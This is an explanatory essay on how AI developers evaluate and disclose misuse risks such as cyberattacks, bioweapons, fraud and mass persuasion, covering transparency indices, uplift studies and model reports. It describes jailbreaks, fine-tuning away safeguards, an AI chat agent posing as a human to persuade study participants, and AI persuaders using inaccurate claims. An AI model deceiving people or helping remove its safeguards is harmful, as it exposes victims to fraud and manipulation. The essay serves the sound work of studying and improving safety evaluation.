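# Why AI developers withhold evaluations of intentional harm, and the case for disclosing them

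## What is an evaluation of intentional harm, and what is there to disclose?

An evaluation of intentional harm tests how much an AI model could help someone trying to hurt others, for instance by defrauding them, breaking into their computers or designing a weapon. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products are general-purpose, and skills that help a virologist or a security engineer can also help a criminal. Developers, the companies and groups that build models and decide on their release, usually run these tests before release and describe them in a model report (often called a system card or model card). People disagree about how much of the testing the report should include. Publishing it lets outsiders check a claim of safety, but may also help a malicious reader cause harm.

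*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), which graded ten leading developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, offers a usable definition of intentional harm. Indicator 54 covers fraud, disinformation, scams, cyberattacks, the design of weapons or pathogens, and any illegal use of the model. The index found that none of the ten developers had evaluated several intentional harms. Indicator 52 covers unintentional harm, such as bias and toxicity. The harm is unintentional when a manager sorts job applications with a model and never notices that it marks women down. It is intentional when a swindler uses the same model to write fake job offers and collect applicants' bank details.

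The index's list is wider than what most developers test. They concentrate on dangerous capability evaluations, which measure how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the usual subjects in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Ordinary fraud is not among them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) separates these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, even when no user wants it to.

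To earn the point for indicator 54, a developer must evaluate several intentional harms "rigorously" and report the results no later than the model's release. Bommasani and colleagues use "rigorously" to mean with precise quantification, and they expect that scores on standard tests will usually be enough. Indicator 55 requires the evaluations to be reproducible. The developer must either publish the test data or describe them well enough for an outsider to build a reasonable facsimile, and must describe the procedure in enough detail to resolve any difference between the outsider's results and its own. A developer that explains why it cannot make an evaluation reproducible may still get the point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate harm indicators with a general one on risk evaluation and tied reproducibility to published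 code and prompts. The new requirements are stricter about method but less specific about which harms count.

### Five forms of test

A good test starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they might do it, and what the AI model would contribute. The developer can then find out in several ways whether the AI model could make that contribution.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It produces a percentage that developers can compare across models and over time, and because scoring is mostly automatic, they can easily rerun it on each new version. Its weakness is that being able to answer questions about an attack doesn't mean being able to carry one out.

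An agent task closes some of that gap. The model is given a goal and tools, such as a command line on a computer, and has to work by itself. The result is a success rate or a count of the subtasks it completed. The Frontier Model Forum classifies agentic tests as benchmarks in its taxonomy of biological tests, but it also separately covers tests of whether a model can carry out the steps independently, beyond knowing what they are.

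In red-teaming, experts probe a model without a fixed set of questions and follow up whatever looks promising, often playing the role of a particular attacker. This can reveal harms that nobody had thought to write a question about, but it seldom measures how often they occur. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* presents red-teaming as a way to identify risks that testers can then measure more systematically.

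None of this shows whether the model helps people do more than they could with a search engine and a library. To measure that, researchers run an uplift study. They give one group of people the model, give a comparable group only the ordinary tools, and set both the same task.

Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose that 12 of 30 people succeed with the model and 9 of 30 succeed without it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +34 points, so the result is consistent with both a very helpful model and a useless one. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift", and a reader who did not know the group sizes would be far more reassured than the result justifies.

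The last form is the safeguard test, which measures how often harmful requests get past a model's safeguards. Safeguards, such as refusal training or a filter on the model's answers, are meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Testers may use a fixed list of requests or have red-teamers search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass the safeguards.

### Safeguards off, safeguards on

A model that scores 20% on a benchmark about dangerous chemistry may be unable to answer the other questions, or its safeguards may be making it refuse. Testers can only tell which by running it with the safeguards off. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a maximal capability evaluation. Testers take a model that has been trained to follow instructions but has no safeguards yet, then use prompts, added software and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to try to reach the upper limit of its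 ability.

That upper limit matters because attackers can remove safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, list three routes: jailbreaks, the fine-tuning services that developers sell, and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the developer has published the weights, anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away. A test with safeguards on measures what a user can extract from the product as sold. It gives only a lower bound on the harm, since somebody may later find a new jailbreak.

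Bowen and colleagues consider what each combination of capability and compliance means for release. A model that lacks the dangerous capability and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release, even with open weights. If it lacks the capability but complies, release may still be acceptable, but the developer has learnt that it needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model. A model that has the capability but reliably refuses may be fit for use through the developer's own servers, but the developer should not release its weights. If a model has the capability and complies, the developer has to improve the safeguards before any release. If a developer publishes results for only capability or only compliance, readers cannot tell which case applies.

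Labels do not always show whether a model would still refuse requests during testing. In CyberSecEval 3, a set of cybersecurity tests by Meta, models labeled "without guardrails" still refused requests, as the same paper points out, so the scores may understate what those models could do.

### The parts of an evaluation

A developer can publish some parts of an evaluation and withhold others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, divides what to report into 28 criteria. For most purposes, seven broader parts are enough. One is elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. Another is the human baseline, which is the score of people on the same test. The table applies all seven parts to an invented benchmark that tests whether a model could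 help a beginner win the bread prize at a village fair.

| Part | What the developer could publish | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A beginner with a home oven wants to beat trained bakers. Experts think beginners lose because they cannot work out why a loaf failed. | Whether the test bears on the feared outcome |
| Method | 40 short-answer questions. Two bakers wrote the answer key, a third checked it, and bakers marked the answers. | Whether the questions and the marking are sound |
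| Test items | "A loaf rose well, then sank in the oven. Why?" Answer: it proved for too long. | How hard the test is |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, web search on. Testers tried five prompts and kept the best. | Whether the model could have done better |
| Scores with a human baseline | Model 70%, give or take 14 points; professional bakers 62%; beginners with a search engine 35%. | Whether 70% is a lot |
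| Transcripts | The model's full answers to all 40 questions. | Whether the 12 failures came from ignorance, refusal or a misread question |
| Conclusion | "The model may match a professional at diagnosing failed loaves. We will run an uplift study before release." | What the developer made of the score |

A missing human baseline can hide the main finding. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results only with those of earlier Gemini models, and showed that it was somewhat better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had faced a harder format.

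How a test is run can matter as much. OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on an early version of that virology test, in a format where the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to show the improvement.

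The conclusion is also more convincing if the developer commits in advance to how it will interpret the scores. McCaslin and colleagues give full marks only to a developer that states which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before or after running the test.

### Four things called withholding

"Withholding" can mean that a developer ran no test, or that it ran one and did not report the results. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened. Bowen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation, which could mean either. A developer that ran no test could settle the matter by saying so. Bommasani and colleagues generally give credit to developers that openly state they do not do something, but they note that such statements are exceedingly rare. Meta disclosed slightly more about Llama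 3.1. It wrote that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users, but it gave no score and did not make clear whether the safeguards were on.

Developers sometimes publish a score without explaining the method behind it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the questions required recall of facts or planning, or whether a high-level summary counted as a good answer.

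In the mildest case, the developer explains how it built, ran and marked the test but keeps the questions and data private. It can partly remedy this by printing one sample question with the dangerous words blacked out, so that readers can see how demanding the task is. Reed and his co-authors compared three model reports from spring 2025, and none contained a sample question, redacted or not.

Danger is a possible reason for keeping test questions private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* extends that reason to some results: if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. But danger does not justify withholding the fact that a test was never run.

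### Information hazards and attention hazards

This danger is called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, because knowing that something is possible may be all a capable person needs.

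An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public. There are many ways to do harm, so a malicious person would have to search for a long time to find an effective one, and experts shorten that search when they publicly discuss the most potent options. In an evaluation, hazardous data is most likely to be in the answer key and the transcripts, while a detailed threat model could create an attention hazard even if it contains no secrets. Partly for this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks.

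Bostrom observed that secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in exploring it. He was cataloguing ways knowledge can do harm, and he explicitly left open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of publishing.

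## Which deliberate misuses should be evaluated, and how is each measured?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* counts everything from scams to designed pathogens as intentional harm, and no single test could cover that range. Public research is detailed enough to compare four kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, and mass persuasion. In each case, a good test measures something close to the harm and compares the result with what people can already do without the model. Getting close to the harm is easier for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because researchers can let a model attack a dummy computer network but cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus.

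### Cyberattacks

Models might let attackers break into more networks, or let people with little skill do what only experts can do now. Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. A rigorous test therefore measures how many of those steps a model completes by itself, and how often it completes them all.

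The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out a cyberattack on a simulated corporate network it built, called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed the attack on a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts,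 which no earlier model had done.

With only ten attempts per version, the apparent improvement could be luck. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6. The success on the second network makes luck less likely. The difference might not matter much to an attacker who can fail without consequences, because he can keep trying until the model succeeds.

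In a real network, a failed attempt usually alerts the defenders. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network, which a real intruder has to gain first. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access and told it to attack. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

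AISI also has a collection of shorter tasks, but the best models solve nearly all of them. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that AISI expected to take an expert eight hours or more, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. A more capable model would have got the same score. AISI acknowledges that these models are at the limit of what the collection can measure, and it is building harder tests that include defenders.

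Neither kind of test measures uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. A model that can do 20 hours of expert work might greatly increase what a teenager can do but add little to a foreign intelligence service that already employs hundreds of experts. To measure uplift, researchers would have to have people of different skill levels attack the same network, with and without the model.

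### Biological and chemical weapons

Most people who might want to make a biological weapon don't know how, and those who try to learn from books struggle with the practical side of laboratory work. The main worry is that a model could coach them through it. The most direct safe test is an uplift study in which novices attempt a harmless version of the work. Two such studies published in early 2026 seem to contradict each other.

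Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments hard problems to solve on a computer. Novices got about 5% right with the internet alone and over 17% right when they also had access to several leading models. Their success rate was thus about three and a half times as high with AI. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical help with laboratory problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while human experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

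*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models affect novices' work in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to work out the method without instruction and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

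The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, but that difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got slightly further through almost every procedure, reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning AI hinders people, to 2.62.

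So few people finished that the main comparison had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they would have missed a doubling of the odds about two-thirds of the time.

Still, low numbers don't fully explain the disagreement. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, the factor Zhang and colleagues measured, about 17 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. Differences between the models don't explain it either, since both studies used leading models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

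A better explanation is that the two studies tested different things. In a benchmark question, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, guess what matters, and describe it to the model. He may then be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences, because the models often made mistakes. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

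One result in the computer study also suggests that the benefit of AI depends on the task. On a long virology exercise, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared: people with it scored 53% and people without it 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper had turned the exercise from finding the literature into interpreting it, which left less room for AI to help. (Some participants also received incomplete instructions on that exercise, so it is weak evidence by itself.)

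The need for manual skill may not always protect us. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three molecular biology tasks. Every model did better than the median human expert on all three, although the experts had up to five hours for each task. The researchers then had an OpenAI model write code for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure, joining pieces of DNA. A person set up the equipment and passed on error messages, but the robot did the handling and succeeded in all three experiments. Someone with access to such a robot may need less of the manual skill that held back the novices in the laboratory trial.

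In one of the three tasks, agents had to get DNA orders past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, so the test did not measure whether they could do it.

None of this research covers chemical weapons. The laboratory trial also left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools have appeared since the summer of 2025.

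### Fraud and scams

A model could help a scammer by explaining how to run a scam, writing the messages, or talking to the victims itself. Researchers have found little cause for alarm in tests of how models explain scams, but a good deal in tests of how they talk to victims.

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), all at AISI, tested whether models would explain how to commit crimes. They worked with police and policy experts to write sequences of 12 requests that follow a crime from planning through to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The crimes were romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to trick employees into sending money. The researchers put these requests to 14 models in more than 20,000 evaluations and had another model grade the responses on a six-level scale.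 In 88.5% of cases, the model refused or gave only generic information, and in 5.6% it gave information that was at least ready to use. That share rose to 22.5% for two models whose safeguards had been removed by further training.

The average understates the risk, because a criminal can choose whichever model helps him most. The two models without safeguards were also small, with about 8 and 24 billion weights, so the test didn't show what the strongest models in it would have produced with their safeguards off. Mai and colleagues used only simple tricks to get round refusals. They had no group attempting the same tasks with a search engine, so they relied on experts to judge what an ordinary search would have turned up. They also tested only text, although much of the AI-related fraud on record involves fake images and video.

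Studies of AI-written phishing messages differ mainly in how closely they test the effect on a real victim. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written phishing emails, tailored to their targets, as less suspicious than phishing emails from an archive. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people who knew that the messages were simulated chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. What people say they would do in a survey may differ a lot from what they do when busy with a full inbox. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, who had agreed to take part in a study of emails, and counted actual clicks. According to Mai and colleagues, the emails deceived 11% of the volunteers. Measuring uplift would also require knowing how many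 people would have clicked on emails written by a human scammer.

*Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) measured uplift in attackers' ability to carry out a phishing exercise. All 15 students who had AI completed it, compared with 3 of the 15 who had only the internet. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even in groups this small. But the study measured whether beginners could complete the exercise, not whether their phishing would deceive anyone.

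The most worrying evidence concerns scammers' conversations with their victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines scams in which a stranger befriends or courts the victim for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. In one division they mapped, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust with them, mostly by typing scripted messages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

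To find out whether AI could replace those workers, the researchers had 22 people chat on WhatsApp every day for a week with two partners. Participants believed both were human, but one was an AI agent, with deliberate typos and delays to make it convincing. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

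The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and a professional scammer might have done better. The AI and the humans recommended different apps, for different reasons, so part of the gap may reflect which app sounded more useful. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. Still, the experiment is closer to the real crime than any rating of suspicious emails, because people who believed they had made a friend did what that friend asked.

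The AISI team concluded that current models offer fraudsters little uplift through information, while Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to automate most of their conversations. Both can be right, because scam gangs already have playbooks and experienced managers and so gain little from a model that explains how to run a scam. They need thousands of hours of patient conversation, which a model can supply, although the insiders say trafficked workers are still cheaper than models. A developer that tests only whether a model gives harmful instructions will therefore miss the help these gangs would value most.

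Researchers can test scams without deceiving anyone by having models play the victims too. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) does this to test whether models will run an advance-fee scam in an online marketplace. With this method, researchers can run many conversations cheaply and publish the transcripts. It can show whether a model will run the scam and how, but not whether a person would have paid.

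### Persuasion and disinformation

A government or political campaign could use a model to argue with millions of people at once, whether or not the arguments are true. A rigorous test measures how much the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group and with skilled human persuaders, and whether the change lasts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did,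 and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers forced it to write at human length and speed. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. This suggests that a persuader would lose little by spreading disinformation, but the researchers asked the models to persuade people with information, so they did not directly test a campaign of deliberate falsehoods.

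In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised 7p more per person and the AI raised 21p more. Fraud researchers could use this design, because it measures real payments from participants' own money while limiting their loss to a small bonus.

The effects faded within months. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

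Anyone trying to sway an election would also have to get people to talk to the model. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give that much time to a stranger's political message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, the number of people reached may matter more than how convincing each message is. Their experiments show that a model can out-argue an expert in a conversation someone has agreed to have. To estimate the effect on an election, we would also need to know how many such conversations a campaign could start and how often it could repeat them.

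### What the developers track

Many leading developers have a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers they watch for, the level of capability that would trigger extra precautions, and the precautions themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that no one has identified yet.

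Developers differ on whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, but dropped it in an April 2025 revision that kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through rules on how its models behave and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

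Both decisions came before Hackenburg and colleagues published their results, which strengthen the case for tracking persuasion but don't settle it. An AI that beats world-champion debaters clearly has an unusual capability. But an effect of 1.9 points after several months, among paid participants, is far from what OpenAI defines as severe harm, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much harm such an effect would cause.

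Developers generally neglect fraud in their frameworks. OpenAI's has no category for it, but Meta's February 2025 framework lists large-scale scams among the catastrophic outcomes of cyber capabilities, and Meta's CyberSecEval 3 includes a test of automated phishing. More commonly, developers forbid fraud in their usage policies, train models to refuse requests for it, and close the accounts of people they catch.

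Refusal tests are a poor substitute for capability tests for these misuses. When Mai and colleagues openly stated a criminal purpose, models refused nearly all the requests about identity theft. When they presented the same requests as legitimate work, such as security research, the models gave noticeably more help. A developer that tested only the openly criminal requests would have thought its model safe. Romance scams are even harder to catch, because most of the conversation is ordinary friendliness that a model has no reason to refuse. Gressel and colleagues ran their scam dialogues through three popular content filters, including OpenAI's, and none of the dialogues were flagged.

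### Rare catastrophes or everyday crimes?

The frameworks give priority to harms that are improbable and enormous. One reason is simple arithmetic:

Expected harm = probability of the event × harm if it happens

Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and few ordinary crimes committed with a chatbot could match that. But nobody knows the real probability, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 10. Estimates of fraud losses are also uncertain, but seldom by a factor of 100.

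A stronger reason is that some harms may be too severe to learn from after they happen. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed what had caused them. Stelling and colleagues argue that this approach may fail for AI because some possible harms are irreversible or global, and a company cannot wait for the first engineered pandemic to find out that its safeguards were inadequate. It can apparently take this approach with fraud, because if scammers start to misuse a model, the developer can detect them, close their accounts and improve the safeguards, and most of the damage will be limited and repairable.

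That assumes the developer would notice. Mai and colleagues point out that criminals try to avoid detection and incident reports rarely specify which model they used or how its safeguards performed. In the scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, victims often don't know who deceived them, let alone what software wrote the messages, and the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. Testing before release is more valuable here because a developer trying to learn about fraud from experience has only scattered complaints, whereas accident investigators have a wreck to examine and usually a flight recorder.

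The harm is also large. Mai and colleagues cite romance fraud losses of £106 million a year in the UK alone. Gressel and colleagues report that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years. That total is still below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition, and it is spread over a vast number of separate crimes. A threshold designed for single disasters will tend to miss this kind of harm however much the total grows, because no single scam comes close to the threshold.

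Defenders of the current priorities can fairly object that these losses mostly predate AI and that what matters is how much a model adds to them, but the same objection applies to weapons. The best public trial of novices in a laboratory found no significant uplift in completing the core work, and developers rightly keep testing for it because the trial was small and models have improved. The trial of AI in romance scams was much smaller and did find a difference. Uncertain evidence of uplift is a reason to keep testing for biological weapons and to start testing for fraud.

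A sensible developer would spend most of its testing effort on weapons and cyberattacks, where a mistake could be irreversible, but it could also run a capability test for fraud, which can take far less work. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and 153 people. The AISI fraud evaluation needed expert advice to design, but once the requests and the grading scale existed, software could run and mark it on each new model. A developer's fraud test would need to measure whether the model can win a person's trust over days or weeks, as well as whether it will explain how a scam works.

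## How much do developers publish today?

In 2023, leading developers published almost nothing about deliberate misuse of their models, such as for weapons, hacking or fraud. Several now publish test results, but very few give enough detail for an outsider to repeat a test or even judge how hard it was. The evidence comes mainly from three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which count how many developers disclose something, and from an audit of three model reports, which examines how well the developers explained each test.

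### From none of ten to four of fourteen

In the 2023 edition, seven of the 100 indicators dealt with risks. A developer could earn points for describing its model's risks, demonstrating them, evaluating unintentional harm, evaluating intentional harm, making each of those evaluations reproducible, and having outsiders evaluate the risks. Bommasani and colleagues awarded the ten developers 17 of the 70 available risk points (24%) and 31 of the 50 capabilities points (62%). OpenAI got every capabilities point for GPT-4 and four of the seven risk points, tying with Meta for the highest risk score. Amazon, Inflection and Hugging Face got no risk points. No developer got the point for evaluating several intentional harms.

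Six months later, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) applied the same indicators to 14 developers. Four had evaluated intentional harm and five unintentional harm. More had taken the easier steps of describing risks (12) and demonstrating them (8). The researchers noted that developers often released no reproducible evaluations of either risks or safeguards. The official summary, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), reports no real progress since 2023 in areas that include evidence of how well safeguards work.

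A change of method accounts for an unknown part of the rise from none of ten developers to four of fourteen. In 2023, the researchers searched public documents themselves. In 2024, they asked each developer to report on all 100 indicators, then discussed the scores with it over several weeks. Developers made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some may have gained the point for intentional harm by describing tests they had already run. OpenAI, scored again on GPT-4, changed only one disclosure, which concerned the detection of AI-generated content. The group of developers also changed, with two dropping out and six joining.

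The count of four may also be too high, because the researchers usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point. Five of the 19 developers they contacted did not take part. Developers that decline to describe their practices probably publish less than those that agree, so the true share across the industry was probably lower than 4 in 14.

### Why the 2025 figures cannot continue the series

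In the 2025 edition of the index, 4 of 13 developers got the point for evaluating risks. This is not directly comparable to the 4 of 14 from the year before, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the index. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also merged the indicators for intentional and unintentional harm, along with those for a model's limitations and trustworthiness, into a single group on risks.

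A developer that tests its model thoroughly for racial bias but never checks whether it helps criminals would not have earned the point for intentional harm in 2024, but could earn the point for evaluating risks in 2025. A developer that tests for help with biological weapons, keeps its questions private and explains why could have earned the point for reproducibility in 2024, but could not in 2025, because Wan and colleagues require published code and prompts.

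The averages are also hard to compare. Developers earned 32% on risks and 40% on capabilities in 2025, so the gap had narrowed from 38 points in 2023 to 8. Most of the narrowing came from a fall in the capabilities score, so it doesn't show that developers had become nearly as open about risks as about capabilities. The new indicators explain much of that fall. Twelve of the 13 developers published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts. None adequately disclosed contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which makes scores unreliable.

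The 2025 edition is more useful for comparing developers, since it scored them all on the same indicators. The table shows how nine of the 13 scored on five indicators about risks and safeguards.

| Developer and model | Lists the risks it considered | Reports risk tests at release | Names the outside testers it hired | Reports how well its safeguards work | Publishes code and prompts for risk tests |
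|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | No | No | No | No | No |
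| xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

A "no" means the developer did not meet the index's standard, though it may still have published some results. Google, for instance, published results of chemical and biological tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro but got no point for reporting risk tests. The indicator requires a developer to publish its results when it releases the model, which may explain the missing point.

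IBM was the only developer to publish a reproducible risk evaluation. This proves that publishing one is possible, but IBM may have had less to fear from doing so. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, whereas Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2023 that some of the most capable systems cost hundreds of millions. Tests of a weaker model are less likely to reveal anything dangerous. The 2025 indicator also covers every kind of risk, so IBM could have earned its point without publishing reproducible tests for deliberate misuse.

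Scores at or near zero are more worrying when the developer has released the model's weights. Wan and colleagues name DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba among the most influential developers of open models, and none of the three got the point for reporting risk tests. A developer cannot recall an open model if a danger comes to light later, so evidence about what the model can do without safeguards is most valuable before the weights are released. Developers can release weights and still report risk tests, as IBM and AI21 Labs did.

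Anthropic and OpenAI each scored three of five points on risks and one of four on capabilities. Meta shared first place on risks in 2023, but in 2025 it scored one of five points, which was below the average.

Even published information can be hard to find. Six of the 13 developers, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, did not submit a report in 2025, so the researchers gathered their disclosures by searching company websites, papers and model reports. They also had an AI agent make the same search. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information they had found on 8. If specialists can miss that much after weeks of searching, an ordinary reader has little chance of finding everything.

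### What a good model report contains

The index can show that a developer published an evaluation, but not whether a reader could understand it. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to fill that gap. The standard, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks.

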